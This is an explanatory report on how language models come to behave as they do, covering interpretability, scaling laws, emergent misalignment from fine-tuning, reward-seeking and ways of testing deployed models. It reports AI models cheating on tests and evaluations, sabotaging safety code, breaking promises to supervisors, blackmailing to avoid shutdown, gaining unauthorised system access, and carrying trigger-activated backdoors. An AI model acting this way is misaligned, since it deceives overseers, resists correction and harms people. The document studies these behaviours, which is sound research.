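Anthropic's interpretability team has since stopped aiming for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours safety research likely to produce benefits within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for models in everyday use, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from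 ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One reason for Anthropic's change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, which increases the need to look inside the models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

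*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the translation tools. It uses two copies of a model. The first learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the second learns to rebuild the snapshot from those words alone. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered some situations as tests, although its output never mentioned this. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods.

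Another tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who worked with Olah on some of the early research, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He presents this as a working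 hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what one counts as a single job. The Information reported on the research under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Neurons picked out harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

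Even if Cammarata is right, labelling the neurons would not be enough to explain how a model works, just as someone with a dictionary may still be unable to follow an argument in the language. The addition example took both a label for each feature and a tested account of how the features combined. Researchers have such accounts for a modest number of behaviours, so large language models are no longer unreadable, though nobody can read them easily.

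### What developers can predict

Developers can forecast a model's loss well before they train it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula of the kind researchers call a scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because most passages could reasonably continue in more than one way. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The team's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives:

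1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Using ten times as many weights and tokens takes about a hundred times the computing and gives a predicted loss of 1.81. Researchers at Epoch AI later reanalysed the data and got somewhat different constants but kept the same formula. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

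Predicting what a model with a lower loss will be able to do is much harder. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14 to about 16 per cent. The formula does not show which tokens account for the rise, whether they are the answers to sums or the endings of common phrases, for example. Trott makes the same point in *How a model got its weights* about the curves that developers watch during training, which combine grammar, word meanings and everything else the model is learning into one average. Rare skills barely affect that average, so they can appear without any visible change in the curve.

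A test that counts only fully correct answers can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent accuracy per digit, it gets 17 per cent of whole answers right, and at 90 per cent, it gets 59 per cent right.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

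This arithmetic was central to a dispute that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic, for example, stayed near zero until the version with 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

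A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps on a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to reward nearly right answers, the improvement became smooth.

The scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but later findings show that some abilities do form quickly inside a network. Trott and a colleague studied how small models learn to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models made little progress until they had trained on about 2 billion tokens, and then improved sharply. In the smallest model, attention heads that link the ambiguous word to the informative one developed as performance improved, and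 disabling such heads made performance worse. These jumps happened during the training of a single model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

A smooth curve under a more lenient scoring rule is also little help to anyone who needs the exact answer. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on a test of whether a decision was sensible given what was known at the time, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

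In other respects, training is more regular than the comparison with a plant suggests. Trott describes research by Tyler Chang and colleagues on small language models. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each word was. They then came to resemble predictions based on the previous word alone, then on the previous two, and so on. Other researchers compared models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, most clearly in the larger models.

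Olah had noticed something similar in networks' circuits. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview, he compares networks to animals with similar anatomies, because the same features and circuits form even in networks with different architectures and training data. Random starting weights therefore probably don't explain why large models are hard to predict. The main obstacle is that nobody has a theory for predicting which abilities a given dataset and amount of training will produce.

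### Whether anyone chose the behaviour

Developers choose some of a model's behaviour. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it guessed "Pickleball", though it had no information on the name. When they asked about Batkin's sport in the chat format, it replied that it could find no definite record of him. Post-training had taught the model to avoid such guesses when answering as an assistant. Developers intended this effect but did not write the circuit that suppresses the guess.

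Other behaviour is just as plainly unwanted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to what it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had not chosen this behaviour, but it had described both faults before, so the behaviour was not wholly unforeseen. Anthropic's decision to switch off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests also contributed, as did a misconfigured test environment that gave them access to the internet.

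Soares's example is a chatbot that flatters a user in a manic state and confirms that the user's physics theories will change the world. OpenAI had tried to prevent this, and Soares takes the failure as proof that developers do not get what they train for. That is true if "what they train for" means what they intended, but less clearly true if it means what they rewarded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of its GPT-4o model, whose training had followed a reward that people chose. The company later explained that it had added this reward, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and can favour agreeable answers.

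Describing models as "grown" makes it easy to miss that some unwanted behaviour comes from engineering mistakes. If a company rewards popular answers and gets flattery, it has made a mistake that it can find and correct. Developers can more reasonably say that nobody chose the result when a behaviour has no evident connection with anything they rewarded. This can happen because training on one task can change behaviour on quite different ones.

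### Narrow networks are trained too

All of this is also true of narrow systems. Gradient descent set the weights of AlphaZero and AlphaFold, and nobody wrote the methods they use to judge a chess position or predict a protein's shape. Narrow networks can also be hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when researchers first studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the size or the training data, he could interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them.

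At the other extreme, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer trained only to add whole numbers. Researchers worked out the whole algorithm it had learned and verified it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also learned addition by gradient descent, but people fully understand only the small network, which does nothing else. Training alone therefore does not make a network opaque; its size and the breadth of what it does also matter a good deal.

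Opacity also matters more in a system with broader uses. A spam filter can go wrong in only two ways, by blocking a good email or letting a bad one through. A test on fresh mail measures how often it does each, so its owner can manage without knowing how it works. AlphaZero's errors in chess are limited too, because even its strange moves are legal. Nobody can list all the ways a language model that runs programs and uses the internet could go wrong, so its developers have more reason to understand its procedures and predict its behaviour.

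A broad model also uses the same parts for different tasks. When researchers inserted their adding network into a larger one and trained the combination on both addition and subtraction, the larger network reused the addition circuits for both tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature to add 36 and 59 and to work out the year of an article in *Polymer*. A developer who retrained the model to add differently could therefore change its citations too, without having looked at them.

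## How training on one task changes behaviour on others

Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples of one kind of work, such as answering customer emails. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so it can change behaviour unrelated to the examples.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

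*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the best-known case, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports further experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asks for ordinary help and the reply contains only code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

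After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests, which the original model rarely did. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4o itself graded the answers for harm, and a separate check removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers had not intended, 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Among the other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

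In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Insecure code is helpful when a teacher requests it, but not when it is slipped into a stranger's program. The team therefore suggests that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

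Fine-tuning on insecure code did more than remove the model's safety training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not start giving malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The insecure-code models did give such advice, yet they still mostly refused openly harmful requests.

Four in five answers were still acceptable, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But the experiment shows that the effect spreads far beyond programming, which is what matters most for anyone who fine-tunes a broad model.

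### Why a narrow classifier cannot fail this way

Narrow systems can also learn the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Such a classifier could do badly at a new hospital and hurt patients, but its errors would all be wrong answers about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia.

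A spam filter retrained on deliberately wrong labels would still only mislabel emails. It has no other skills that the training could disturb, and a test on correctly labelled mail would measure the damage. GPT-4o can output any text, so a test of its programming skills would not reveal that its advice about marriage had changed.

### Other examples that spread

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of the resulting sequences, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples. Sequences from a model with no such instruction had almost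 no effect. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports.

Training on harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour on other subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and others trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as a liking for Wagner, which together matched Adolf Hitler. That model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone who checked these examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

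### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

Researchers designed all of these datasets to be peculiar, so ordinary training may not have similar effects. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, and chose tasks where a model could cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. They made this more likely by first training the model on documents that described ways to cheat.

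After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it deceived people and sabotaged code meant for safety research, although the training had never rewarded either behaviour.

The team then changed the instructions in the training tasks to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the other misconduct. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It resembles the control with the security class, since in both cases the model learns the same behaviour but the prompt makes it legitimate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes inoculation prompting as a partial mitigation and cites evidence that unwanted behaviour can still spread.

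How far behaviour spreads also varies. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that tricks learned in one flawed training environment carry over to others "in structured but limited ways". In several cases, tricks that a model discovered through reinforcement learning also lasted longer than tricks copied from another model's examples.

### The account based on characters

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects among them. Text on the web is written in the voices of teachers, swindlers, fictional villains and many others, and a network predicts it better if it models who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something roughly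 like a character in a story that the model is writing.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told employees that it would bring them snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". It is hard to imagine a training task that rewarded this, but a helpful office worker in a story could easily say it.

The account explains emergent misalignment as an inference about character. It can be written like the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with characters in place of tasks:

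p(answer) = Σ p(answer | character) × p(character | training examples)

Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 against the Assistant being malicious, and a hidden security flaw is 1.5 times as likely to come from a malicious programmer as from a careless one. Twenty such examples multiply the odds of malice by about 3,300, bringing them to roughly 3 to 1 in favour. A malicious character also gives bad advice about marriage, so such advice becomes more likely too. If the user has asked for flawed code, malicious and helpful programmers would both supply it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example shows why changing the request could matter so much.

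Good evidence supports part of this account. Betley and colleagues found that a base model also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the effect does not depend on post-training, as one would expect if the characters come from pretraining. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a fine-tuned model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits, and other researchers have used such patterns to increase or reduce emergent misalignment.

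### What the character account leaves unexplained

The formula doesn't predict which characters a given dataset will favour, and people have been poor at guessing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before seeing the result failed to predict it. An explanation offered after the result deserves less credit than one that predicted it.

The same paper also suggests an explanation for the spread that doesn't depend on the model adopting a character. A model can learn to give harmful answers only on the topic of its training examples, but learning to give them on all topics is a more stable and efficient solution. This makes sense, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and when to stop giving it. The two explanations are compatible, since the model may learn the general solution by adopting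 a malicious character.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report an average correlation of only 0.107 between tests of good behaviour across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The correlation should be much higher if one character controlled all of a model's conduct. The first principal component accounted for 28 per cent of the variance, compared with 15 to 21 per cent for shuffled data. Good conduct therefore has a common factor, but it is far weaker than the one researchers have found in tests of ability, so a model may be honest about its sources and still cheat on its programming tests.

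The effect of format is also hard to explain on this account. The number-trained model gave misaligned answers most often when questions resembled its training data, and insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of Python code. The model may well play different characters in different settings, but a defender of the account then needs to explain which setting brings out which character.

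The discussion-forum version of *The persona selection model* calls persona selection a useful mental model but says that its authors are unsure how complete it is. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* identifies long reinforcement learning as a particular difficulty for the model, because a character chosen in earlier training may not persist through it.

### Training that favours the grader

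Reinforcement learning rewards a model based on scores from a grader, which may be a program or another model. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

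Their method is to make the two conflict. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reverse the preferences. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate:

grader gap = (share of code in the style when the grader rewards it) − (share in the same style when users prefer it)

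A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. If the documents don't affect the model's style, the gap is zero. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated whom each model had been trained to favour.

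They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a training run meant to improve its capabilities. The model sided with the grader more often in later stages, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

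Some cases occurred without special documents. In one, a late version of o3 answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even ones.

These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also appeared only on some tasks and in one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking, but nobody has shown that it always does.

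One possible reason for the difference is the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of practice, split evenly between environments. A trick that works in only one environment is useful in 1,000 rounds if there are 10 environments, but in only 10 rounds if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 rounds either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. This is a problem for developers, who would also choose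 varied training to make skills spread.

### Comparing the two accounts

Each account explains some of the experiments better than the other. Sabotaging safety research did not improve the scores of Anthropic's model on its programming tests, so a dishonest character explains the sabotage better than a tendency to follow the grader does. That tendency better explains the late version of o3. An honest character should keep its promises whatever the grader rewards, but this model mostly kept them only when its documents indicated that honesty would be rewarded.

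The character account could also describe o3 as having become an ambitious employee who does whatever the boss measures. That may be a fair description, but an account that can add a new character for each result does not predict much. Both accounts also predict that permission to cheat will reduce the spread, the character account because cheating with permission is no longer a sign of bad character, and the other because the reward no longer conflicts with the instructions.

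Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes the more neutral term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that training can make more or less influential. A malicious character and a habit of following the grader could both be cognitive patterns in the same model. The term does not settle which pattern will have more influence in a particular case, but that is a better question than which account is right about every model.

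### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is the clearest case from a product in wide use. The company began to remove the update three days after releasing it. Its later explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A model trained to win users' approval can end up agreeing with an angry person, and so fuel their anger without being directly rewarded for doing so.

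The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to go ahead. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

This case is easier to explain than the insecure-code experiment, but nobody intended the change, and the model had passed its tests. Anthropic says that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science", and gives flattery and invented facts as examples of unsettling changes in deployed models.

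### Training good conduct broadly

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow task, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with invented conversations about 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health and law. In one conversation, a user drafting an article about turmeric asks whether a medical trial the model mentioned earlier is real. Training rewards the model for clearly retracting the claim and offering only evidence the user can check.

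The team trained one model on a mix of 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement learning and 5 per cent these conversations. A comparison model used the same amount of computing on ordinary reinforcement learning alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of conduct, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and three scores were significantly worse.

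In a stricter experiment, all of the special conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception. When the researchers deliberately trained models to give unsafe medical answers, the model already trained on good traits in several fields worsened less outside medicine than the comparison model did.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, outside researchers Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training conversations were not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve. The work on reward-seeking raises a further doubt. A model that had learned to recognise what graders want would also score well on tests of honesty, so the higher scores do not prove that a model would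 behave well when it detected no grader.

Developers have also started to teach models the reasons for rules, because a reason can apply to cases the rule's author did not think of. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies faced invented dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic could forbid blackmail, but a model that had learned only that rule might find another way to keep itself running. In the security-class control, a stated purpose changed what GPT-4o learned from identical code, which gives some indirect support for teaching reasons.

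OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is now based on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and OpenAI has removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec is evidence of what the company wants but not yet of what its models have learned, because OpenAI is still exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

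### How much control developers have

Developers can steer a model's behaviour in a direction they choose, and they can often reverse a change they dislike. In work that Betley and colleagues review, broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. A modest amount of further training on good examples then reduced the misalignment considerably, even when those examples came from another field. Stopping training early is less promising. In an open model that Betley and colleagues tracked during training, skill at writing insecure code and misaligned answers did not develop closely enough together for a developer to keep the skill and avoid the misaligned answers.

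Some changes are also easy to miss. Betley and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Anyone who tested it without the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

Forecasting is improving for behaviour that developers already measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning will change a behaviour:

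rate of change in log-odds ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour before a training step, g is the reward advantage, or how much better those attempts score than the rest, and κη is a constant for the training method. Given the same advantage, a behaviour found in half of all attempts changes about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 per cent, and a behaviour that never occurs cannot grow. The report found that behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict behaviour afterwards, although its frequency can change dramatically. Adding the reward advantage makes the prediction more accurate.

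To use the equation, a developer has to name a behaviour and count how often it occurs. That would work for a known form of cheating, but it would not have helped anyone who fine-tuned a model on bird names and had no reason to test its answers about the telegraph.

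## Predicting and testing a language model in use

Suppose a company wants software to sort customer emails into five folders. It could train a classifier, a narrow system like a spam filter, or prompt a language model to do it. With the right tools, the language model could also answer the emails and issue refunds. Both systems might sort perfectly in a trial, but that result justifies much less confidence in the language model once it can do more than sort.

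### What 500 tests show about a classifier

The company draws 500 emails at random from recent mail, and the classifier puts every one in the right folder. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of 500 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^500, and the highest plausible p is the one that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 500 = 0.6%

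The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If n representative tests produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. One failure in the 500 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.9 per cent. The company would need 3,000 tests with no failures to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

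If a classifier handles 2,000 emails a day and misfiles 0.6 per cent of them, about 12 emails a day stay in the wrong folder until someone moves them. A manager can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing how the classifier works.

The bound holds only while the mail stays the same. If the company launches a new product, emails about it might make up 5 per cent of the mail, and the classifier might misfile a fifth of them, which would add a percentage point to the failure rate. The company therefore has to watch for changes in its mail, but little else unless it retrains the classifier.

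### Why the bound lapses for a language model

Suppose the language model also sorts the 500 emails without a mistake. The rule of three gives the same bound of 0.6 per cent for this version of the model, with this prompt and this kind of mail. If the surrounding software accepts only a folder name from the model, the company has made a nearly narrow system out of a broad model, and it can rely on the bound almost as much as it would for the classifier. The main difference is that each email becomes part of the prompt, so a customer could change where an email goes by writing instructions in it.

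The bound no longer holds if the prompt changes, even by one sentence, because every output probability depends on the whole prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 per cent with one that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. But in four models, a prompt against cheating increased it. A company that edits its prompt therefore can't assume that the change will have the intended effect, or that its old test results still apply.

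Giving a model new tools lets it fail in new ways. None of the 500 sorting tests could have revealed a wrongful refund, because the model had no way to issue one. Even a tool that seems unrelated to the task can affect the model's performance. For example, better memory features greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Users also change their behaviour. Once people learn that a machine approves refunds, some will write emails designed to obtain one, and a sample of last month's mail will contain few of these. Other AI agents can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the company ran several copies of its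 email agent with a shared record of closed cases, one copy might start closing complaints without answering them and others might do the same, which a test of a single copy could miss.

The company can repeat its tests after each change. This works for sorting, because staff can check a folder in seconds and will usually agree on the right one. Testing replies is much harder because they can be good or bad in many ways, and so is testing for rare but costly mistakes. To be confident that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than one email in 10,000, the company would have to run 30,000 tests without a wrongful refund, then do so again after the next change.

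### Habits that lead to bad predictions

People who have worked with narrow systems often ask for one accuracy figure, which makes sense for the classifier because its failures are all much alike. But Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Suppose two language models each handle 97 per cent of the company's emails correctly. One fails on long legal complaints, which staff read anyway, and the other fails on changes of address, which nobody checks. The company should prefer the first model.

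Dhar and colleagues recommend plotting success against task difficulty. They also propose a single measure of generality, based on how little the successes spread out along that curve. The curve is more useful than this measure because a system that could do only the easiest tasks would score well on the measure.

An average also leaves out the cost of each failure. If a model misfiles 2 per cent of emails, at £1 each, and wrongly issues refunds for 0.1 per cent of them, at £60 each, then per 1,000 emails the misfiling costs £20 and the refunds cost £60, even though the refunds hardly affect the accuracy figure.

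Other mistakes come from treating a model like a person. An employer can reasonably infer from a good exam result that a candidate has related skills, but this inference is weaker for language models because their abilities are uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model with a high overall score also may not lead in every subject. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. However, Epoch's Jaeho Lee puts it three points behind Fable on programming in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

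A model may also pass an exam without using the skill the exam is meant to test. The models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks with the ordinary prompt but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some had found published solutions online. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also found cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

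The opposite error is to conclude from one blunder that a model is generally incompetent. For about two years, people shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* explains that a system that predicts tokens is poorly suited to counting letters, so the error was weak evidence about its other abilities. Many chatbots now pass such questions to a counting program, though they may fail to use it when they need it. The company should still take a blunder seriously as evidence about similar tasks. If its model miscounts the items in an order, for example, someone should test whether it also miscalculates refunds.

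A model's answer about what it would do may not predict what it does. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently took the harmful action even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

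People also fail to live up to their principles, but an employer can usually compare what a person says with a record of their past conduct. A model's account of its own workings can be wrong too, as when Claude described a method of addition it had not used. Even if the email model explains the refund policy correctly, staff have to give it the refund tool in a test to find out whether it follows the policy.

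### Four working descriptions

Without test results for a situation, a user needs another basis for guessing what a model will do. Researchers have offered several descriptions of language models, and each helps with some predictions and misleads with others.

The most familiar description of a language model is that it is a text predictor. This helps to anticipate many errors. For example, a common word will sometimes replace a rare one, as when GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In the email system, a reply might name a popular product when the customer had asked about an obscure one with a similar name. But someone relying on this description would also expect failure at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which contain no words and resemble little in the training text, and GPT-6 Astra did very well at them. Even if Astra only computes probabilities for tokens, that is true of everything it does,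 so it doesn't help to predict any particular action.

*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, an idea that work on persona selection later developed. In its example of twenty questions, the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the user asks for the final answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. A person would have had one object in mind, but the model only has to keep playing the character. The description predicts behavior less well when a character should be consistent. It would not have predicted that a late version of o3 would keep or break a promise depending on what the grader rewarded.

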